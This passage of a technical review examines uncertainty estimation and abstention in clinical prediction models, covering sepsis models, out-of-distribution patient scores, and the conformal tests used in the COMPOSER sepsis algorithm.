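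Four hours before sepsis, the model caught 85% of cases with about 0.5 false alarms per true alarm. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), the hospital's existing points system, produced about 2.5. This comparison was too favourable because it set septic patients shortly before sepsis against other patients shortly before discharge, when most are stable. Futoma and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their follow-up study of 51,697 admissions, where they matched each septic patient with four others and compared them at the same fraction of their stays. On this harder task, the original model produced 2.2 false alarms per true alarm, even though it had to catch only 80% of cases, and NEWS produced 3.2.

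The improved model in the follow-up reduced the figure to 1.4. Futoma and colleagues made four additions in sequence: training labels at several hours around the onset of sepsis, the more flexible kernel, drug effects and missingness indicators. They tested each addition only on top of the earlier ones, so the results do not show how a network with indicators but no Gaussian process would have performed. They also ran a more realistic test, in which the model calculated a risk every hour from past data only and an alarm counted as correct if sepsis followed within 48 hours. The improved model produced fewer false alarms than NEWS at every level of sensitivity, but the test included no other models.

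### A joint model of measurements and event times

Soleimani and colleagues went further in the same year by using the distribution of risks to decide whether to raise an alarm. Their model links a multi-output Gaussian process for ten signals, including heart rate, blood pH and creatinine, to the time of septic shock.

The link is the hazard, which is the rate at which shock occurs at a given moment among patients who haven't yet had it. For a prediction made at time t, the hazard at a later time s is

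λ(s; t) = exp(b + a(s − t) + γᵀx + f̄(t))

Here b sets the baseline and a controls how the hazard changes over the coming hours. The list x holds recorded facts, such as the time since the first antibiotic, and γ holds their weights. The last term, f̄(t), is a weighted sum of the ten signals' past values, in which recent hours count for more. The probability of shock within the next Δ hours is then

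H = 1 − exp(−λ(t; t)(e^(aΔ) − 1) / a)

As an invented example, suppose the hazard is constant at 0.01 per hour. The probability of shock within twelve hours is then 11%. If f̄ is higher by 1, the hazard is 2.7 times as large and the probability is 28%.

A weighted sum of Gaussian process values is Gaussian, so f̄ is Gaussian, and gaps in the record increase its variance. Because H always rises with f̄, putting the 95th percentile of f̄ into the formula gives the 95th percentile of H. The same holds for every other percentile, so the model produces the whole distribution of H without random draws. This shortcut depends on the simple form of the hazard, and an arbitrary neural network would still need Monte Carlo propagation.

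Training maximises the joint probability of the measurements and the event times, so the kernel settings have to fit the patients' readings as well as predict shock. The adapter's loss, by contrast, depends only on the labels. Training also evaluates each patient at a series of times before the event, so the model learns from incomplete records like those it will be given in use.

Treatment complicates the event times because a patient who received antibiotics and never went into shock might have gone into shock without them. For such a patient, Soleimani and colleagues treat the time of shock without antibiotics as unknown but later than the treatment. If shock followed despite treatment, they assume only that without treatment it would have come between the treatment and the observed onset.

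The distribution of H, like the interval in the lactate example, leaves out model uncertainty because the hazard's weights are single estimates. The model also assumes that values are missing at random, although Soleimani and colleagues describe how clinicians' suspicion determines when tests happen.

### When to alert, stay silent or wait

At each evaluation the system can raise an alert, stay silent or wait for more data. Soleimani and colleagues assign a cost to a missed event (C_miss), a false alarm (C_false) and waiting (C_wait). If H were known exactly, the expected cost would be H × C_miss for staying silent and (1 − H) × C_false for raising an alert.

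Because H is uncertain, these costs are uncertain too. The policy compares the costs at a pessimistic percentile, such as the 95th. Silence is most costly when the risk is high, and an alert is most costly when the risk is low. If the 90% interval for H runs from h_low to h_high, the three costs are

silence: h_high × C_miss

alert: (1 − h_low) × C_false

wait: C_wait

and the system takes the cheapest action. Suppose a missed shock costs 100, a false alarm 20 and waiting 18. For the lactate example, this gives:

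| Estimate of risk | Silence | Alert | Wait | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, 18% to 66% | 66 | 16 | 18 | Alert |
| Twelve hours, 1% to 45% | 45 | 20 | 18 | Wait |
| Twelve hours, single value of 7% | 7 | 19 | 18 | Stay silent |

With these costs, the system waits only if the interval is more than 8 percentage points wide. When the interval is that wide, the system stays silent if all of it is below 18%, alerts if all of it is above 10%, and otherwise waits. A system that used only single risk estimates would never wait at these costs, because at every risk either silence or an alert has a lower cost than waiting. At other costs, it would wait whenever a patient's estimate fell within a fixed band around the alert threshold, and the band would be the same for all patients. The policy of Soleimani and colleagues instead widens the band for patients whose records are uncertain.

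The policy is deliberately cautious and does not minimise the average loss. At twelve hours the average risk is 12%, so silence would have an average loss of about 12, lower than that of an alert or waiting. The policy avoids silence because the loss from silence is calculated with a high risk and the loss from an alert with a low one, although both risks can't be true at once. Under the Bayesian argument that a forced decision should rest on the best available probability, silence would be the better choice here.

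Waiting makes more sense if new information is coming, but the policy only applies a fixed penalty for waiting and doesn't estimate what the next measurement might reveal. If nobody repeats the lactate test, the interval at 24 hours is 0.4% to 37%, and the policy still waits and would do so indefinitely. A ward would need to link waiting to an action, such as requesting a new blood sample.

### The septic-shock experiment

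Soleimani and colleagues used data on 3,151 patients from MIMIC-II, a public database of admissions to a Boston hospital. They trained their system on 2,363 patients and tested it on the other 788, of whom 101 went into septic shock. For each test patient, the system made five predictions, spread evenly over the two days that ended 15 minutes before shock, censoring or the end of the stay.

They compared it with five other methods. One used the same kind of Gaussian process but passed only its means to the hazard model. Another fitted a smooth curve to each signal separately and used the resulting values in the hazard model. The remaining three were logistic regression, a support vector machine and a recurrent network, which all received averages over four-hour windows with the gaps filled in. Every method could abstain, but the five comparison methods could base that decision only on a single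 risk estimate.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | True positive rate at a 20% false positive rate | Highest true positive rate with precision above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model with waiting policy | 0.84 | 75% | 68% |
| Gaussian process means | 0.79 | 62% | 51% |
| Smooth curves | 0.78 | 61% | 40% |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 57% | 18% |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 62% | 21% |
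| Recurrent network | 0.80 | 59% | 12% |

The true positive rate counts all shocks, and abstaining before one counted as missing it, so a system couldn't improve its score by declining the difficult cases. The largest differences are in the last column, which is the most relevant to a ward where each alarm takes up a clinician's time.

Some of the improvement from 51% to 68% over the version with means may come from training the Gaussian process and the hazard model together rather than from using uncertainty, because that version fitted them separately. Each result is also the best from a search over that method's cost settings, apparently on the test patients, and the joint model had one more setting to search over than the others.

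The choice of patients limits what the experiment shows about missing data. Soleimani and colleagues included only patients with at least two measurements of every signal, because several of the comparison methods perform poorly with fewer. Their own model doesn't require this. The experiment therefore excluded patients with the greatest measurement uncertainty, those for whom staff never measured at least one of the signals.

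### Whether a network with missingness indicators would do as well

These early results date from 2016 and 2017, and the neural networks used for comparison were small. Later work has developed parts of the approach. The deep Gaussian process that Septiandri and colleagues described in 2025 carries uncertainty about missing inputs through to its output, but it predicts blood pH rather than the risk of a clinical event. The forecasting model that Klötergens and colleagues published in 2026 could in principle supply draws from distributions that aren't bell-shaped.

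A sceptic could object that none of this machinery is necessary. A strong network can take the last value of each signal, its age and a missingness indicator, and learn from many thousands of patients how often the event follows such a record. In symbols, both approaches estimate the same quantity:

P(event | record) = ∫ P(event | z, record) p(z | record) dz

The Gaussian process pipeline calculates the right-hand side and relies on the kernel and the bell shape being roughly right. The network estimates the left-hand side directly. It can also learn from the timing of tests, which an ordinary Gaussian process does not. Shukla and Marlin's results support the objection, since their interpolation does not represent uncertainty, yet they report that it outperformed a range of baseline and recent models.

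The studies of sepsis and septic shock do not refute this objection. Futoma and colleagues gave their comparison network no indicators, and Soleimani and colleagues trained theirs on 2,363 patients and describe no indicators among its inputs. Indicators may also have an unfair advantage in the Duke data, where the definition of sepsis requires a blood culture and an abnormal laboratory result, so frequent testing partly predicts the label itself.

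The simpler network may well be the better choice if the goal is an accurate average risk, but accuracy doesn't measure the uncertainty around that risk. For example, two patients might each have a 12% risk, the first with a fresh lactate result and an interval from 6% to 22%, and the second with a twelve-hour-old result and an interval from 1% to 45%. A network with indicators could correctly give both patients 12%, and 12% of patients like either one would have the event. No measure of accuracy or calibration based on those scores would show that a new blood test could change the second patient's treatment and would probably matter much less for the first.

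Developers can check the interval by hiding a recent lactate result, calculating the interval, and then restoring the result to see whether the new risk falls inside, as it should about 90% of the time. None of the studies of the adapter, the Duke model or the joint model reports such a check. Even if the intervals passed, the check would cover only patients whose lactate staff chose to measure, and the intervals might be wrong for other patients.

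## Scoring how unfamiliar a patient is to the model

A risk interval built from Gaussian-process draws covers only uncertainty about unmeasured values, so it can be narrow even for a patient unlike anyone in the training set. To abstain on such patients, a system needs a separate score for how unfamiliar they are.

### A Gaussian process over patients

In the earlier examples, a Gaussian process described one patient's lactate as a function of time, and its kernel compared two moments. A Gaussian process can also describe risk as a function of a patient's features x, such as age, heart rate and lactate. The kernel k(x, x′) then compares two patients. The formulas for the mean and variance stay the same, but the variance now grows with distance from the training patients instead of the time since the last reading.

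As a simplified example with a continuous outcome, suppose that 100 training patients all have identical features and that the prior variance and noise variance are both 1. For a new patient who is d length scales away, the variance is

1 − (100/101) × exp(−d²)

This gives a variance of 0.01 for a patient identical to the training patients, 0.64 for one who is one length scale away, and 0.98 for one who is two away. With 10,000 identical training patients, the variance at distance zero falls to 0.0001, but the other two values barely change, at 0.63 and 0.98. For the same reason, adding ten thousand adults to the training data would barely reduce a model's uncertainty about a child.

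A Gaussian process is difficult to apply directly to hospital records because computing time grows with the cube of the number of patients. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) report that one could not scale to their data from about 21,000 intensive care stays in one database and 38,000 in another. When they trained it on subsets, it did not converge to useful solutions.

Distance also becomes less informative as the number of features rises. Ulmer and colleagues described each stay with 588 features. If those features were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary patients would typically be about 34 apart. A patient with four values 3 standard deviations from average would typically be only about 35 from the others.

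### Gaussian processes on learned features

Deep kernel learning puts a neural network g in front of the Gaussian process. The network condenses the record into a short list of learned features, and the kernel compares those:

k(g(x), g(x′))

The Gaussian process replaces the network's usual last layer, and training adjusts its kernel and the network together. A few inducing points represent the full set of training patients.

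Li, Rao and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records*, using British general-practice records with linked hospital data. They predicted whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of heart failure, diabetes or depression within six months. The heart failure data set had 788,880 patients, of whom 8.3% developed the condition. The corresponding figures were 913,799 and 11.3% for diabetes, and 1,453,012 and 16% for depression. Every model used the same transformer, a network that processes a patient's diagnoses and drugs in sequence, as a language model processes words.

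Two of the six models ended in a Gaussian process with 40 inducing points. Three had an ordinary output layer but treated some of the network's weights as uncertain. Li and colleagues proposed the sixth, which combined the two ideas so that uncertainty about the learned features carried through to the Gaussian process.

The choice made little difference to how well the models ranked patients. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.93 to 0.95 for heart failure, 0.83 to 0.84 for diabetes, and 0.77 to 0.78 for depression. The uncertainty estimates differed more. Li and colleagues drew 30 predictions for each patient and compared their spread between correct and incorrect classifications. With a plain Gaussian process as the last layer, the spread either didn't distinguish the two groups or was larger for the correct classifications, when it should be larger for the incorrect ones.

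The combined model's spread went in the right direction, and its most confident predictions were more accurate than those of the other models. But it separated correct from incorrect classifications most clearly in only one of six comparisons and tied in another. For diabetes, its separation was the weakest of the three models that Li and colleagues measured this way. Their claim that it captures uncertainty better than both parent methods is therefore too broad.

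A score can also do well in this comparison without measuring unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues note that the spread of a patient's predictions is closely tied to the average of those predictions. Misclassified patients tend to have predicted risks near 50%, where probabilities have more room to vary. The test patients were a random 30% of the same population, so none were chosen for being unfamiliar.

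Deep kernel learning can fail to detect unfamiliar patients because the network learns only the features that help it predict the outcome. Suppose a network has learned that risk depends on the sum of heart rate and temperature, both in standard deviations from average. A patient with a heart rate 3 above average and a temperature 3 below has a sum of zero, the same as an average patient. This patient is 4.2 from the average in the original measurements, but the distance in the learned feature is zero, so the Gaussian process returns a small variance.

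*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) to prevent this. SNGP replaces the output layer of an ordinary network with an approximate Gaussian process and, after every training step, limits how much each hidden layer can stretch the distance between two inputs.

The limit also keeps distances from shrinking to zero in a network where each layer adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for two patients a distance d apart differ by at most cd, the patients leave the layer between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart. With c = 0.5 and four layers, the final distance is between 6% and 506% of the original. Two patients with different inputs therefore can't end up at the same point, but the bounds on the distance between them are loose.

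SNGP produces its variance in a single pass through the network, with little extra computation. The follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that an input's distance from the training data matters as much as its distance from the boundary between a yes and a no. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% is close to the boundary even if the training data include many similar patients, while one with a predicted risk of 2% may be far from any training patient.

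SNGP's average prediction combines both distances, so it can mislead if it is the only output. If the mean logit is −3, the predicted risk is 5% when the variance is zero and about 20% when the variance is 9. Unfamiliarity pulls the predicted risk towards 50%, so a ward with an alarm threshold of 10% would get an alarm when the model should have abstained. The system therefore has to report the variance separately.

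### A separate model of the predictor's errors

Deep kernel learning and SNGP require access to the network and permission to retrain it. A hospital that buys a finished model may have neither. Kim (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Rule-Based Models*, instead fits a Gaussian process to the errors of an existing yes-or-no classifier. The method needs only a set of labelled cases and the classifier's answer for each. If π(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong about a case with features x, then

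π(x) = logistic(g(x))

where g is a Gaussian process with an average of zero. A strongly negative mean for g indicates that the classifier is usually right about similar cases, and a mean near zero indicates an error rate near 50%. A high variance indicates that there were few similar cases from which to judge. The system abstains if the mean is too close to zero or the variance is too high. If the mean is strongly positive, it reverses the classifier's answer.

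None of Kim's data were clinical. One experiment used Wi-Fi signal strengths to predict which room a device was in. Kim trained a rule-based classifier on one region of the data, fitted the error model to 500 cases from an overlapping region, and tested the system on a sample from all regions of the data. Accuracy rose from roughly 50% to 80% when the system abstained on half the cases.

The other experiment used photographs. The classifier was trained to recognise dogs using only photographs of dogs and vehicles, and the test set added cats, horses and other animals. An error model fitted to 1,000 photographs performed about as well as SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain. It was slightly worse when the test photographs came from the same categories as the training set. The error model took 10 minutes to fit, whereas each SelectiveNet run took 500 minutes. But Kim trained SelectiveNet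 for 10 rounds instead of the 300 in its published code, and chose the kernel settings partly by looking at the results.

A hospital would have to adapt the method for a risk model. A prediction of 30% is not wrong when the patient stays well, so there is no simple error to learn from. The Gaussian process could instead learn a correction to the predicted risk on the logistic scale, but computing time would still limit it to a modest number of cases.

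### Ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and dropout

Another way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several models and see whether they agree. Kompa and colleagues illustrate this by resampling a small heart disease data set 1,000 times and fitting a logistic regression to each resample. The predicted risks for one patient had a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, while those for another had a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Kompa and colleagues would seek more information about the second patient before acting.

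A deep ensemble applies the idea to neural networks. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, average their predicted risks and use the spread of those risks as a measure of model uncertainty. The networks give similar risks for types of patient that are common in the training data, because the data constrain them there, but they may extrapolate differently for rare types.

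A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution and draws new weights for each prediction. (It is different from a "Bayesian network", which is a diagram of how variables depend on one another.) Training can only approximate the correct distribution, and Kompa and colleagues warn that variational inference, a common way to do this, underestimates that distribution's spread.

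Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. Many networks already use dropout, which switches off a random set of units at each training step. If developers leave it on during prediction and run the same patient's data through the network many times, the predictions vary, and under certain assumptions this variation approximates that of a Bayesian neural network.

All three methods produce a set of risks for one patient. The entropy of the average risk, which is highest at 50%, combines outcome and model uncertainty. Mutual information isolates the part due to disagreement:

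mutual information = entropy of the average risk − average entropy of the individual risks

If two networks both predict 50% for a patient, the entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit, each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is zero. If they predict 10% and 90% for another patient, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is 0.53 bits. An abstention rule based on the entropy of the average would treat both patients the same.

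In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019), Dusenberry and colleagues trained an ensemble of 200 recurrent networks on intensive care records from MIMIC-III to predict death and, in a separate task, diagnoses. The networks performed almost identically over the whole data set, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one. But their predicted risks for an individual patient could vary widely, and a hospital that deployed only one network would not see this variation. Dusenberry and colleagues also tested Bayesian versions of the network, and Li and colleagues interpreted the results as favouring uncertainty in only the first and last layers over uncertainty in every layer.

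This is good evidence that the choice of network can matter for a single patient. It does not show that disagreement identifies unfamiliar patients, because Dusenberry and colleagues did not test on new patient groups.

### Density scores

A density score ignores the outcome and the risk model. It estimates how common a record like this one is in the training data, using only the features. The simplest version measures the Mahalanobis distance from the training average μ, using the covariance matrix Σ of the features:

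D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix, which makes it sensitive to unusual combinations of values. For example, lactate and blood pH might have a correlation of −0.8. A patient with lactate 2 standard deviations above average and pH 2 below then has a distance of 2.1, because the two usually move in opposite directions. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, the distance is 6.3, although neither value is extreme by itself.

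Other density scores allow for more complex patterns. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar records well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a record is unfamiliar. Probabilistic principal component analysis is a similar but simpler, linear method. A normalising flow learns to transform the training data into a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and can then calculate a probability density for any record. The local outlier factor compares the density of records around a patient with the density around that patient's nearest neighbours.

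These scores can flag the patients a model is meant to find. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) point out that patients who will have a rare outcome may look unusual just because it is rare. Only 4.9% of the patients in their data died or returned to intensive care. They advise developers to check the scores of the rarer group separately.

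### Tests on patients unlike the training set

Researchers test these scores by training a model without some group of patients and then mixing that group with ordinary test patients. They measure detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random patient from the excluded group gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random ordinary patient. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the excluded patients tend to get lower unfamiliarity scores than the ordinary ones.

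Ulmer and colleagues trained models to predict death from the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III and in eICU, a database from many American hospitals. They compared single networks, dropout, a Bayesian neural network and several kinds of ensemble with two density scores, one from an autoencoder and one from probabilistic principal component analysis. The unfamiliar groups differed from the training patients in sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission, and newborns were an additional group in MIMIC-III. In another test, they multiplied one random feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might.

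No method, including the density scores, reliably detected any of the patient groups except newborns. On corrupted records, most of the networks did worse than guessing, and they got worse as the corruption became more extreme. Larger errors should be easier to detect, and they were for the density scores, the Bayesian neural network and the anchored ensemble, which ties each network to a different random starting point to keep the networks diverse. But the Bayesian neural network predicted death poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 in MIMIC-III, compared with about 0.85 for most other models.

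These findings conflict with the view of Kompa and colleagues that dropout and ensembles estimate uncertainty well on unfamiliar data. They based that view on a general benchmark of deep learning under changing data, so the hospital data are more relevant evidence for an intensive care model.

Failing to flag a group matters more when the model predicts poorly for it. When Ulmer and colleagues left men out of the MIMIC-III training set, most models still predicted men's deaths with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, so failing to flag men did little harm. For newborns, most models scored between 0.34 and 0.38, meaning they tended to give higher risks to babies who survived than to those who died. Emergency admissions were the worrying case, because the models predicted deaths less well than for men (0.71 to 0.75 for most) and barely flagged these patients as unfamiliar. Some of that loss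 may come from the smaller training set, since emergency admissions made up 87% of the stays.

Zadorozhny and colleagues proposed that developers build such tests for each new model, using three kinds of unfamiliar patient: those outside fixed entry criteria such as age, those temporarily outside the criteria, for example because they are on a ventilator, and those with a new disease. They also recommended that clinicians inspect the patients with the highest scores to check whether the features responsible make medical sense.

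They applied this advice to 15,753 patients from an Amsterdam intensive care unit, with a model that predicts death or readmission within seven days of discharge. In one test, they trained the detectors on patients on their last day in the unit, and the normalising flow detected patients four or five days from discharge almost perfectly. In other tests, the flow scored 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure, and above 0.90 for those with confirmed or suspected COVID-19. The autoencoder and principal component analysis scored above 0.70 for the COVID-19 patients.

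These results look much better than those of Ulmer and colleagues, partly because the groups were easier to tell apart. Patients far from discharge are visibly sicker, and the 56 features included ventilator-related measurements such as tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath. The COVID-19 records came from a separate data collection, so they may differ partly because of how staff recorded them.

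Zadorozhny and colleagues also tested DUE, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network with SNGP's limit on stretching. DUE was the only detector whose score did not rise steadily as patients got further from discharge.

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 24 scores, 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The table gives a selection of detection scores. In the first two columns, the unfamiliar patients came from the other database. In the rest, they came from the same database as the training patients but differed from them in the way shown.

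| Score | Other database, trained on eICU | Other database, trained on MIMIC-IV | Not first admitted to cardiac unit (MIMIC-IV) | Not white (eICU) | Aged 70 or under (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Normalising flow | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| DUE | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance on a residual network's features | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
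| Confidence of a simple network | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Confidence of a transformer | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The best scores detect patients from another database almost perfectly, but no score does much better than guessing at detecting patients who differ in ethnicity or age. The flow that did well in Amsterdam scored 0.32 on patients from other care units, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that a score will work at another.

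Near-perfect detection of patients from another database is also of limited use. Ulmer and colleagues found that models trained on either of two databases predicted deaths in the other about as well as in their own. A detector that flagged every patient from the other database would have made the model abstain on all of them for no benefit.

Three papers from 2026 extend these tests but do not settle the comparison for hospital records. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* evaluates networks trained on 40,406 MIMIC-III admissions, with 5,357 newborn admissions as the unfamiliar group and mutual information as the score. This test is easy because age is one of the 44 features and newborns were the only group that the earlier methods could detect. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues built a benchmark for models that predict cancer survival from scans, whose unfamiliar cases come from scanners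 with different settings. In *ADAPTOOD*, Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance and a second measure to judge how far a new set of heart tracings has drifted from the training data. They use the result to decide how much of the model to retrain, not to withhold predictions for individual patients.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

A detection score of 0.13 means that in 87% of pairs, the network was more confident about the patient from the other database. The earlier lactate model shows how this happens. It calculated risk as logistic(−3 + 1.5x), where x is lactate in standard deviations above average. At x = 3, the risk is 82%. If a typing error turns 3 into 30, the risk is 100% to many decimal places. The further a patient lies on the high-risk side of the boundary the model learned, the more certain its output becomes, even if no training patient had similar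 values.

An ensemble doesn't necessarily help. Suppose three models have slopes of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. At x = 3 they disagree, giving risks of 65%, 82% and 92%, but at x = 30 all three give 100%. Their outputs before the logistic step at x = 30 are 33, 42 and 51, so measuring disagreement on that scale would reveal the problem.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found this pattern in eICU when they repeated the corruption test. As they multiplied a feature by 10, 100 and 1,000, the detection score based on a simple network's confidence fell from 0.41 to 0.27 and 0.14, while the autoencoder's score rose from 0.81 to 0.88 and 0.90. Transformers were less prone to this fault, but in a two-dimensional example they still became more confident as points moved away from the data in some directions.

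### How filling gaps with the mean hides an unfamiliar patient

Density scores avoid this overconfidence, but they depend on how developers fill missing values. Suppose a patient has four abnormal laboratory values, each 3 standard deviations from average, and that the four are uncorrelated. If staff measure all of them, the patient's distance from the training average is

√(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = √36 = 6

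If the values followed bell curves, about three ordinary patients in ten million would be that far from the average. If staff measure none of the four values and the system fills each gap with the training mean, every term is zero, so the distance is 0. The patient's condition is the same in both cases. A typical patient with all four results has a distance of about 2, so the patient with no results looks more ordinary than almost anyone staff tested.

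Ulmer and colleagues filled gaps with the mean, which may have contributed to their poor results. But their features included the number of measurements of each variable, so the detectors had some information about what was missing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values in the features they used, so their scores come from a population with more complete data than a ward would have. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* fills gaps with the median, which has much the same effect as the mean.

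A score can't detect that a value is unusual if nobody measured it, but developers can stop missing values from counting as evidence that a patient is normal. One way is to calculate the distance using only the measured variables and compare it with the distances of training patients who had the same variables measured. Another is to draw the missing values from a Gaussian process. If a patient had no recent readings, the four values would then contribute a distance of about 2, as they would for an ordinary patient, instead of 0. Developers can also add missingness indicators to the features, so that an unusual pattern of testing increases the distance.

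### Choosing a score

A hospital that has bought a model that returns only a risk can still use a density score if it has the training data or a close substitute. If it fits the score to its own patients instead, the score measures how unusual someone is for that hospital, and the vendor's training patients may have been very different. A hospital with several hundred cases with known outcomes can fit an error model instead. The risk's closeness to 50% is the easiest score to obtain, but the tests give little reason to trust it.

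Developers who have access to a network's internal features can calculate a Mahalanobis distance on them without retraining. In the comparison by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, this did about as well as the best density scores with a residual network, but less well with a simple one. If retraining is possible, SNGP is attractive because each prediction takes one pass, but DUE's results on hospital records are a reason for caution. An ensemble multiplies the computation for both training and prediction by the number of networks. Dropout needs repeated passes for each prediction, but no extra training if the network already uses it.

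The amount of data also limits the choice of method. An exact Gaussian process is practical for a thousand patients but not for a hundred thousand. The Mahalanobis distance takes little computation, but with 588 features it requires estimating about 173,000 separate covariance entries, so it should be used with fewer features when the data set is small. The local outlier factor becomes slow and uses a lot of memory as the number of patients grows. Flows suit large data sets with mostly continuous measurements, and Zadorozhny and colleagues suspect that categorical features such as type of admission worsen their performance.

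Scoring a patient is usually fast enough for use on the ward. In the Amsterdam tests, every detector took less than 0.15 seconds per patient. Explaining which features made the patient unusual took under 2 seconds for the autoencoder and principal component analysis, but 24 to 68 seconds for the others. The longer delay matters if a clinician is waiting to learn why the model abstained.

A written rule is more dependable than any of these scores for groups that developers know were absent from training. If the training set contained no pregnant women or children, the system can abstain whenever the record shows pregnancy or an age under 18. The scores are for unfamiliar patients whom developers did not anticipate, and they need a cut-off. A distance of 6 is hard to interpret until developers compare it with the distances of familiar patients, as a conformal test does.

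## Conformal tests and the COMPOSER sepsis model

A conformal test makes an unfamiliarity score interpretable by ranking it against the scores of familiar cases. Developers choose a score for how unusual a case is, such as Mahalanobis distance, and a reference set of familiar cases. The test then computes a p-value, which is the fraction of reference cases at least as unusual as the new patient. A small p-value means that few familiar cases were as unusual as this patient.

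Suppose a sepsis model has two reference sets of 200 cases, one from patients who developed sepsis and one from patients who did not. In the septic set, 8 cases are at least as unusual as the new patient, so the p-value is 8/200 = 0.04. In the non-septic set, 30 cases are, so the p-value is 30/200 = 0.15. At a cut-off of 0.05, the patient fails the septic test and passes the non-septic one. COMPOSER makes a prediction if a case passes either test, so it would predict a risk here. It would abstain only if both p-values were 0.05 or less.

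Passing the non-septic test means only that the record resembles some that the model has seen. The patient may still have sepsis, and a separate network has to calculate the risk.

### What the p-value guarantees

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new patient and the 200 reference cases is equally likely. Under this assumption, the new patient is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the chance of being among the ten most unusual is 10/201, or just under 5%. This holds for any score that treats all 201 cases alike, and the data don't have to follow a bell curve.

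The standard formula counts the new case as one of its own references:

p = (number of reference cases at least as unusual + 1) / (M + 1)

where M is the size of the reference set. With this formula, the chance that a familiar patient gets a p-value of ε or less is at most ε. COMPOSER leaves out both additions of 1, so at a cut-off of 0.05 it rejects a patient who ranks among the 11 most unusual of 201, which happens 5.5% of the time. The difference would matter more with a small reference set. With 20 cases, the chance would be 2/21, or 9.5%.

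The guarantee limits how often the test rejects familiar patients, but does not ensure that it catches unfamiliar ones. Random scores would satisfy it while rejecting 5% of both groups. The limit is also an average over all familiar patients. If 2% of them were pregnant, the test could reject every pregnant patient and 3% of the rest and stay below 5% overall.

Repeated testing also increases the share of familiar patients who fail. If 5% of them failed each hourly test and the tests were independent, 71% would fail at least one in a day. The real figure would be lower because successive hours share most of their data, but it could still be well above 5%.

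### How COMPOSER processes a record

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a model designed to warn of sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. Every hour, the model receives 34 vital signs and laboratory tests and six other variables, such as age and length of stay. It carries old values forward and fills the remaining gaps with the mean from the training data.

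COMPOSER then multiplies each value by a weight that falls with the value's age. If staff last measured variable j δ hours ago, the weight is

f(δ, αⱼ) = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼ² δ / 24)))

The weight is 1 for a fresh value and approaches 0 for a very old one. Training sets αⱼ separately for each variable, so measurements of fast-changing variables can lose weight quickly. With α = 1, a value keeps 76% of its size after twelve hours and 54% after a day. With α = 2, it keeps 24% after twelve hours and 4% after a day.

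The inputs are standardised, so shrinking a value towards 0 moves it towards the training average. If α is 1, a twelve-hour-old lactate reading 2 standard deviations above average becomes 1.5. The Gaussian process in the earlier example also returned to the average as the reading aged, but its variance grew. COMPOSER's weight has no variance, so a fresh reading of 1.5 gives the network the same input as the twelve-hour-old reading of 2.

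Shashikumar and colleagues wanted to keep the network from learning how often staff test patients. Their design loses some of the signal in informative missingness but gains some protection against missingness shift.

A small neural network, the encoder, condenses the weighted values into 40 numbers, which the conformal tests use. A case that passes goes to another small network that calculates the risk of sepsis. If a case fails both tests, COMPOSER labels it indeterminate and gives no risk estimate.

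### The cosine score

COMPOSER measures how unusual a case is by comparing the direction of its 40 numbers with those of the other cases. If Hᵢ is the list of numbers for case i, the score is

ηᵢ = − Σⱼ cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other cases, including the new one. The cosine is 1 for two lists that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. A case that points the same way as most of the others therefore has a very negative score, and a higher score is more unusual.

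A cosine depends on the direction of a list of numbers but not its length. The lists (1, 2) and (10, 20) have the same cosine with any other list, so a data error that stretched a patient's numbers without changing their direction would go unnoticed. The encoder may turn many errors into changes of direction, but the score doesn't guarantee that it will.

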